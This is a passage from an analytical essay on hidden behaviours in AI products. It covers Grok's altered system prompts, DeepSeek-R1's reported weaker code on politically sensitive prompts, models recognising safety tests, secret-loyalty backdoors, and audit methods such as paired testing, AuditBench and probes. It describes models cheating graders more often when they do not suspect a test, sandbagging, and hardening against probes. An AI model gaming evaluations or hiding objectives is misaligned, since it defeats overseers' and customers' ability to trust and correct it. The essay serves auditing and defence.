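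Anthropic confirmed the leak, attributed it to human error in packaging the release, and said the leak had exposed no customer data. Its response did not cover the decoys or the undercover mode.

### Unpublished instructions to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to explain instructions in the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. They found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The users discovered this through Grok itself, which revealed the instruction when they examined its reasoning and asked about its prompt.

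Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, replied on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking for approval. xAI removed the instruction. Babuschkin added that users had been able to find it because the company deliberately did not protect its system prompts. That counts in xAI's favour, but a user who only read Grok's answer would not have known that it had left out some sources.

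On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of changes and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

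Users noticed the May instruction because it affected conversations unrelated to South Africa. If Grok had followed it only when asked about the country, many users would probably have taken the answer for the model's usual view. The February instruction was narrower, and users found it only because they examined more than Grok's answer.

In both cases xAI attributed the change to one person acting without permission. If so, the instructions are not clearly hidden vendor behaviour, because management neither ordered them nor knowingly left them in. This makes little difference to the user, because someone with access to the system prompt could still change everyone's answers on a political question, and xAI's controls did not prevent a second change three months later. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, provided the published text is the text Grok receives.

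### ChatGPT's switching of emotional conversations

OpenAI switched emotional messages to a more careful model, which came to light when paying users complained. They had chosen a model, often GPT-4o, and noticed that some replies were colder or more cautious than they expected. Changes in tone are ambiguous evidence, but Lex then found the other model's name in the app's data.

OpenAI defended the model switching as a protection for people in distress. Anthropic later apologised for leaving its users uninformed, but OpenAI did not. ChatGPT names the active model only if asked, so to find out, the user has to suspect a switch and ask at the right moment.

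OpenAI's safety reason is plausible, because a person in crisis may benefit from a model trained for such conversations, but it does not obviously require hiding which model replied. A notice might upset someone who has just written about a death, particularly if it seemed to label the message as a problem. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by naming the model in a small, neutral label on every reply.

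### How these cases came to light

No regulator or commissioned auditor found any of these behaviours through planned testing of the products. Ready read a document that Anthropic had published, and Shou found a file that the company had published by accident. Grok's users discovered one instruction by questioning the chatbot and the other because it misfired in public. Lex's examination came closest to an audit, but it was one user's work and began after people suspected a switch.

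In most of these cases, investigators had written evidence, such as a paragraph in a system card, a line of source code, an instruction in a prompt or a model's name in the app's data. A behaviour that a vendor trains into the weights and mentions nowhere would leave no such evidence. If its trigger were also rare, it might never misfire as conspicuously as Grok did in May. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many hidden behaviours exist.

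The Fable 5 case also gives vendors that only want to avoid criticism a reason to leave silent safeguards out of their system cards. Critics learned about this safeguard because Anthropic had described it, and they might never have noticed it otherwise. As long as outsiders can't reliably detect such safeguards, a vendor that admits to one is likely to face more criticism than a vendor that says nothing.

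## Can a model react to triggers that nobody meant to put there?

The instructions to Grok and the decoys in Claude Code depended on something a person had written, but training can also leave a model with a trigger that nobody wrote. The best-known suspected case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights. That November, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) considers sensitive.

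### What CrowdStrike did

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full R1 model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. Each task stayed the same while the system prompt changed. The prompt told the model to generate code and could also specify who the code was for ("for a financial institution") and a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs").

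The researchers used 121 wordings of the system prompt, which made 6,050 prompts. They sent each prompt to each model five times, collecting 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the responses on the same scale, and judged against those grades, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

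R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no words were added to the prompt. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. That is 8.2 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some refused cases it planned the program in detail and then replied with a one-sentence apology. Since the researchers ran the bare weights, the refusals must have come from training.

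In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site worked and stored passwords properly, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every version from repeated requests had severe flaws, and 35% of the versions protected passwords badly or not at all. Versions for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not give the number of repeats.

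### Is the rise from 19% to 27.2% more than chance?

Sending each of the fifty tasks five times gives 250 responses for each wording, so 27.2% is 68 responses. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, 19% is 47 or 48. The published baseline may instead combine many more responses, which would make it more precise.

The table gives the author's calculation for both cases. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But if somebody tries 121 wordings and none of them matters, about two will still look at least this much worse than a baseline of 250 answers by luck. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of comparisons.

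| Assumed baseline | p-value for this wording alone | After allowing for 121 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 19% of 250 answers | About 0.03 | 1, the maximum |
| 19% of a very large number of answers | About 0.001 | Between 0.1 and 0.2 |

The Tibet result looks convincing on its own but fails the corrected test in both cases. The correction is harsh, though, because CrowdStrike suspected a few political subjects from the start. Combining all the wordings that mention Tibet would be fairer. If ten of them gave 2,500 answers, 23% of them vulnerable, and the same ten without Tibet gave another 2,500, 19% of them vulnerable, the p-value would be about 0.0005. This smaller gap would be much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it publishes neither combined rates nor p-values for them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek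 and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most striking result.

The wording also changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. Isolating the effect of Tibet would require a comparison with an industrial control system in no particular place. CrowdStrike lists that description among those it tested but gives no rate for it. CrowdStrike figures from two months earlier, reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, put the rate for standard requests at about 23%. Against 23% of 250 answers, the p-value for Tibet would be about 0.28 before any correction, which suggests that the choice of baseline matters. It is unclear whether the two baselines cover the same prompts.

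Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make a real difference harder to detect, but a biased judge could produce a false one. Code written for a Tibetan institution may mention Tibet in its comments, and the judge is also a language model that could react to the word. CrowdStrike does not report whether it removed such clues before grading.

CrowdStrike sells security products and gains customers when AI-written code looks dangerous. That is a reason to want a replication by somebody else.

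### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a replication attempt by a researcher posting as gersonkroiz, who tried several sets of tasks and grading instructions, including a prompt about a fictional Falun Gong company that supplied control systems to waterworks. None reproduced the effect. But in one experiment the judge rated 85% of R1's answers vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz also had no background in security and lacked many details of CrowdStrike's design, so the failure weakens the original finding only a little.

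In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consultancy and large US defence contractor, tested newer models for *What's in America's Code?* (2026), comparing code written for a US government agency with code written for nobody in particular. The vulnerability score was higher for the agency's code by 130% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% with MiniMax M2.5 and 5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was unchanged with Kimi K2.5 and 18% lower with Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model.

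The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the firm could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is an average of at most seven or eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 triggers, though the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused politically sensitive tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%.

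A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the firm had used the Chinese models online, so a vendor's filter or system prompt could have contributed to the results. CrowdStrike had ruled out that possibility in its own tests by running the weights. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real officials were unlikely to name their employer in a prompt, and that the published evidence did not support general claims about Chinese models. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. He also answered Olejnik's first point by noting that coding agents read whole projects, and that a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

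The most careful test so far comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo ran Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. Hirundo then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits instead of asking a judge for an opinion. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of the 190 for a Chinese one. By the author's calculation, the p-value for this gap is between 0.02 and 0.03. Hirundo reports three such gaps, and multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this raises it above 0.05.

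The news site anoni.net adds in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of eleven tasks in a small sample. The finding may therefore not extend to other kinds of program. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

### Design, side effect or chance

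CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Heim likewise called deliberate triggers of this kind "pretty implausible" in the models Booz Allen tested, though he said a developer could certainly build them. Nearly three quarters of R1's answers in the Tibet case had no severe flaw, so the trigger would be an unreliable way to sabotage code. But a saboteur might prefer occasional, ordinary-looking flaws because they are easy to deny.

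The differences between groups are more informative. In CrowdStrike's September figures, reported in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, the rate of unsafe code was highest for the Islamic State, at 42.1%. R1 also refused requests for the Islamic State more often than those for Falun Gong, 61% against 45%. This pattern might well come from a model that had learned to treat certain names as bad, since a saboteur working for Beijing would have little reason to target the Islamic State most.

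That is roughly the explanation CrowdStrike prefers. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to avoid or condemn certain subjects. The model could have learned a broad negative association with the names, which then affected the code it wrote. In a related effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow subject produces bad behaviour on others. CrowdStrike offers this explanation as a possibility and did not test it.

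Good evidence supports the first step, political training. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models to write about harmless political claims and about accurate claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones, while V4 Pro's compliance was 55 percentage points lower on the critical requests. Some of the blocking came from the provider's servers rather than the model. The training also differs between companies. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answering plainly that China violates human rights.

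It is less certain that political training leads to weak code. In Booz Allen's tests, Kimi K2.5 refused sensitive tasks, but its code for the US government was no worse than usual. Hirundo found support for the link when it used further training to remove Qwen3-Coder's political alignment. All three gaps were then no longer statistically significant, although the modified model still had one significant gap in another comparison. Further training can also change a model in many other ways, so a useful control would be a second copy retrained for just as long on something unrelated.

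A difference between two outputs may come from incidental wording as well as from random sampling. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied how typos and small rephrasings affect the security of code from several models, including Qwen3-Coder. If a typo can make code less secure, getting less secure code from a prompt that mentions "Tibet" does not show that the model reacted to the word's meaning. An examiner can allow for this by comparing many sensitive phrases with many neutral ones of similar length.

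If the effect on code is real, an unintended side effect is the best of these explanations. The refusals are much better established than that effect, and DeepSeek probably did intend its model to avoid Falun Gong. Only records from inside the company, such as training data or emails like those Volkswagen's engineers sent, could settle what it intended.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a more thoroughly documented reaction that no engineer explicitly programmed. Models' training data includes text about AI tests, and much of their later training consists of artificial exercises with automatic grading. A model that detects what the grader checks can score better, so training may reward this detection.

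When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 with scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime, the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as examples.

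As with Mythos 5, Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure presumably also applies to Fable 5.2, which has the same weights.

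The scenarios were artificial, so the 43% figure doesn't measure everyday use. cheema's main complaint is that the system card includes almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit results would be too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too harsh if it takes a forbidden action because it has concluded that the scenario isn't real.

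A simple way to measure the effect is to change what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

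peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work. The added line could also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. And the experiment measured what Fable 5.2 did after being told about a test, which leaves open how often it would have recognised one unaided.

Developers with white-box access can intervene more directly. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic's approach, which resembles the steering vectors from Fable 5's silent safeguard. Researchers suppress the internal signal that goes with recognising a test and compare the model's behaviour with an ordinary run. If the model misbehaves more often with the signal suppressed, awareness of the test was probably restraining it. Suppressing the signal could disturb something else, so researchers need to check that suppressing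 an unrelated signal of the same strength does not have the same effect.

A model's awareness of being graded may also change little that matters to a customer. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, summarises Anthropic's findings from training Fable 5 on coding exercises where cheating the grader was a particular risk. The model showed unspoken awareness of grading in about 24% of episodes. According to the blog, this awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but didn't change the code itself.

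### When is a known gap a hidden behaviour?

Suppose a vendor finds, as peralice did, that a model cheats 7% of the time under a declared test and 34% of the time otherwise, and advertises only the 7%. This is a hidden vendor behaviour even though nobody at the company wrote a rule for recognising tests, because the vendor knows about the difference and keeps it from buyers. Customers would mostly use the model outside declared tests, much as Volkswagen's customers mostly drove in road mode.

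Anthropic's position is different because it has published how often awareness seems to shape its model's choices, so buyers can know that the audit results are uncertain. They don't know the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic cannot be said to have knowingly left in a particular difference if it has not measured these for Fable 5.2. But if it has measured a large difference and withheld the figure, it is hiding a behaviour despite the general warning.

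The weakness of a standard based on knowledge is that a vendor can meet it by not looking. It would be reasonable to expect any vendor that finds signs of widespread evaluation awareness to measure how this affects conduct that matters to customers, and to publish both rates.

DeepSeek is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported in 2025 that the company had not responded to CrowdStrike's first findings. DeepSeek has presumably heard of the claim since then, but the claim is disputed, so hearing of it does not mean the company knows of a defect. It could test R1 with and without the sensitive names more thoroughly than CrowdStrike did, and publish the result. Releasing a corrected version would not fix the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

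## Can a user find a hidden behaviour by testing the product from outside?

A subscriber to a hosted model has only black-box access. The chance of finding a hidden behaviour that way depends on how often it occurs, how clearly it shows in an answer, and how well the tester can guess the trigger.

### How many tests does a rare trigger need?

Suppose a fraction p of all requests triggers the behaviour, and a tester draws n requests at random from the same mix. The probability that none of them triggers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, this probability has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p requests.

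Willison quoted Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's silent safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. After 1,000 requests without a hit, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%, which is ten times Anthropic's estimate.

These figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones that matter. If the safeguard affected 3% of the requests from a company that trains AI models, about 100 of its requests would probably have included an affected one, while a bakery could have sent a million requests without triggering the safeguard.

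The tester also has to recognise when a test has triggered the hidden behaviour, and one slightly worse answer doesn't prove that it has. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a reader commenting on the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said Opus 4.8's work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

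*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test with fewer requests. The researchers estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method works when risk rises gradually from one request to the next. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by one exact phrase, because the product would respond normally to every request without that phrase.

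A tester can also push the model towards the behaviour, for example with a system prompt that encourages it. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested such shortcuts in *PosteriorBench* by collecting a billion answers from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They looked for simple features such as a swear word or a Chinese character, some of which appeared in only one answer in 100,000. Prompting the model to produce a feature took little compute, but the resulting examples differed a lot from those it produced without encouragement. No method they tried was both accurate and light on compute, even though they knew exactly which behaviour they were looking for.

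### Paired testing

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can test much more efficiently by sending the same task in two versions that differ only in that detail. The tester repeats this with many tasks and compares how often each version fails. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in roughly this way.

Suppose a law firm suspects that a chatbot drafts worse contracts for clients who compete with its vendor. The firm writes a set of contract tasks, each in two versions, one naming a competitor and the other an unrelated company. It sends both versions over the same days, so that an update cannot affect only one of them. It then removes the names from the drafts and has a lawyer mark each one as acceptable or not.

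If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed for each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With the factor 7.85, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If 20% of the ordinary contracts and 30% of the contracts for competitors fail, the firm needs about 290 answers for each version. If the rate for competitors is only 25%, it needs about 1,090. A drastic change is much easier to find. If the chatbot always refused to help competitors, five answers for each version would be fairly convincing.

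It no longer matters that the trigger is rare in ordinary traffic, because the tester puts it into half the requests, but the tester has to guess the trigger first. The firm would need about 70,000 answers to check 100 possible names for the same gap of 20% against 30%, allowing for the number of comparisons, even if all the names shared one set of neutral answers. A trigger that combines two details is harder to find, because changing one detail has no effect if the other is missing.

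Some triggers also can't be tested with two requests that are identical except for the trigger. Fable 5's safeguard responded to the subject of the request, and a question about training a frontier model differs in more than one detail from a question about anything else. A tester could compare Fable 5 with a weaker model on frontier model training and on another subject, to see whether Fable 5's usual lead disappeared on one of them, but that might also have an innocent cause.

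Someone who has the model's weights may be able to avoid guessing, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), but a subscriber cannot.

### How much does a correct guess help?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how auditors' findings depended on how much they knew about the trigger. They audited three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each trained to have a secret loyalty, which is a tendency to covertly advance the interests of one person or organisation. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions.

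The audit used five static techniques, meaning that the auditor wrote the prompts in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of a supposedly private planning note
- removing the chat format and letting the model continue plain text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

For each technique, the auditor sent ten prompts, three times each. Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits for each model and level of knowledge using Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour.

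| What the auditor knew | Best result of any static technique on the three models | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Much the same as for untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Much the same |
| The above, and the condition that triggers this one | 0% | Much the same |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | Much the same |
| Both | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

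The 17% is five of the 30 answers the 7-billion-parameter model gave when asked directly, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The zeros are also imprecise, because a technique that works 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing 30 times in a row. But none of the 1,350 answers the three models gave at the three lowest levels of knowledge revealed the loyalty.

Part of the jump at the fourth level comes from the grading. The grader was told to count an answer only if it named the politician, the condition and the harmful encouragement. At the fourth level, the auditor already knew who the politician was and could put the name in the question, while at the lower levels the model had to produce it unprompted.

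The results with full knowledge are hard to interpret because in those audits Petri played an angry supporter of the politician and asked for help with something extreme. A model with weak safeguards may help such a person whichever politician they support. The smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for the trained model of the same size.

Lamerton and Roger ran a paired test, repeating the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The static techniques found apparent loyalty in 18% of answers about the right politician and 4% to 8% of answers about the others. Petri's scores also separated the right politician from the rest on three of four measures. This is moderate evidence, because the static samples had only 50 answers per name and their margins of error overlap. The auditor also already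 knew the answer.

Searching for a hidden behaviour would take many audits. If an auditor had a list of 100 politicians and 50 possible conditions, running 20 Petri audits for each combination would take 100,000 audits. A customer who suspects a vendor of favouring itself has an easier start, because they already have a likely beneficiary to test for.

Asking a model about its loyalties also produces false confessions. In the static audits, the AI grader flagged 106 answers, but a human check confirmed only 71 of them. Leading questions can prompt a model to invent a secret objective, so a chatbot's confession alone is not enough evidence that it has one.

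The audits leave room for doubt in both directions. The models were small by current standards, and a patient auditor would try more than ten prompts. But the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests, and Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable.

### A case in which outside testing worked

Black-box methods did better in a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, showed up in many conversations. Others were narrower, such as inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was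 right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools.

In one hidden behaviour, which closely resembles favouritism by a vendor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. It then used a tool that makes the model write the next user's message instead of an answer, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

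The tool supplied the guess that paired testing needs. It worked because the model had learned from examples or descriptions of such users and could reproduce them. A subscriber may not be able to repeat this, because a chat app normally adds the markers between the user's messages and the model's automatically. Without control over those markers, the subscriber is closer to the 35.5% result.

Even that figure is probably too optimistic for a commercial product. Every model in the experiment had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

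### Do models that hide something give themselves away?

Testers would not need to guess the trigger if concealment left traces in everything a model wrote. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, looked for such traces. They trained or prompted models to hide their knowledge of a subject, such as athletes or wars, and then asked the models for short stories on unrelated themes. They trained a classifier to tell which stories came from a model that was hiding something.

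The classifier was right more than 95% of the time when the concealment came from training, even for models and subjects it had not seen before. However, the training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive, which a more careful developer might avoid. Accuracy was at most 73% when the concealment came from a prompt, even if the classifier had learned from the same model's stories. Guessing would give 50%. Ten graduate students were right 70% of the time for the trained version and 64% for the prompted one, but they often disagreed about individual stories.

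Prompted concealment was harder to detect in larger models. The classifiers' accuracy fell with size in a family of models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and was no better than chance on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is a problem for subscribers because a vendor can add an instruction to a hosted model's system prompt at any time. A tester might still ask about the hidden subject directly and notice that the answers are oddly uninformative for a capable model, but would first have to think of the subject.

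### What a firm or consumer group could do

A firm should test the product where it normally uses it, with its own account, usual settings and typical tasks. The firm's logs may already contain much of the evidence. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 sessions with Claude Code. Cases in which the tool stopped early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission had risen from none in early March 2026 to about ten a day.

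Laurenzo connected the decline with a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that this change affected only the display. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three other changes. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, which fits the timing in Laurenzo's data. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Laurenzo had been able to detect a problem from the logs, but not to identify its cause.

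Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models, and it had announced the lower default in the product. Still, the bug was much like a behaviour with a hidden trigger. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who started a new session for every task would have missed it. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug, with help from examples that users could reproduce.

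The three changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. A firm that had sent the same tasks through Claude Code and the API could have found that the fault probably lay in the product around the model. Any customer with access to both can run this kind of paired test.

A firm can notice gradual changes by running a fixed set of tasks every week and recording the date, version and settings. It should keep the tasks private and make them look like ordinary work, so that neither the vendor nor the model can easily treat them as a test. A small set of tasks will still miss small declines. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop. If a firm's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, it would need about 2,900 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect this drop,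 according to the formula for paired tests.

A vendor may also treat some accounts differently from others. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of growth described one change as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. A group would need about 150 new accounts for a 95% chance that at least one was in such a test.

Consumer groups have already pooled accounts in this way to study prices. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), three organisations recruited 437 shoppers in four cities to find out whether the delivery company Instacart charged people different amounts. The volunteers put the same products from the same store into their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices (Gardner and Gedye, 2026). Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price.

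Instacart ended the programme that December. Its purpose was to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune (2025). No single shopper could have discovered the programme, because each saw only one price.

A similar group could send the same requests to a chatbot at the same moment and compare the results by country, subscription and app version. Chatbots normally give different answers to the same request, so a single difference is not immediate evidence in the way that two prices for the same item are. Each volunteer would have to send several requests, and the group would have to grade the answers without knowing whose they were. The group could more easily compare things that should be identical, such as whether the app refuses a request or which model it names.

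A device's owner can also watch its network traffic. A home or office router can record when the device connects, which server it contacts and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the content, but the owner can still compare the traffic before and after a suspected trigger, such as a repair or a change of country. Ruter's test in the mine was an elaborate version of this.

For a hosted model, the same record shows only that a request went to the vendor and an answer came back. It also won't reveal a rule stored in the device, like the locks in the Polish trains.

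## What can an auditor who holds the weights find, and what can no inspection find?

A subscriber to a hosted model can study only its answers. An auditor who holds the weights can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change them, and compare them with another model's. A game that researchers organised in 2025 suggests that how much this helps depends on what else the auditor has.

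### A blind audit by four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game. Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score from whatever grades the work instead of doing the work well. They then trained the model not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its objective was.

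Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it requests. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

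The result favours deeper access, but only one team lacked it, so skill or luck could also explain that team's failure. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game cannot show that the weights alone would have been enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

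Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start fresh with each of the 56 models and each tool.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. The auditor runs the model on examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records h, the list of numbers the model produces at one layer, or stage of its calculation. The auditor then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for one kind and low for the other. This requires examples of both kinds, or close substitutes. The fitted probe can then score new requests with very little computation.

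Probes have done well on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUROC results above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Researchers trained some of these probes only on general pairs of contrasting texts that contained no hint of the trigger. A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms if very few requests contain the trigger.

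A probe also has nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger, so it is more useful to a weight holder who monitors a model during everyday work than to an auditor who checks it beforehand. If the trigger turns up in a customer's document, the probe may catch the change in behaviour as it begins.

A developer who expects probes can train the model against them. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studied models that ignore any text between certain markers. Such a model could review a program and miss a marked security flaw, and its report of "nothing found" would look like any other. Probes recovered the ignored content with 57% and 79% accuracy in two simpler versions, where guessing would give 2.5%, but they did no better than guessing on a hardened version.

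Hardening left a different trace, in the model's attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw information from earlier parts of a text. Russinovich measured the attention from later words to the marked passage and compared it with the attention to a neighbouring passage of the same length. The ratio was 1.60 in one unmodified model with 31 billion weights and 0.17 in its hardened version. Across the attacks in the study, defeating one signal exposed the other, but Russinovich doesn't claim that this must always happen.

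The attention measure could also screen a list of candidate markers, and it ranked the true one first out of 192 on every model tested. It could not find the marker without such a list, so an auditor with the weights still needed a good guess at what the marker was.

### Sparse autoencoders and other readers of internal activity

The individual numbers in h seldom have a clear meaning of their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite them as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

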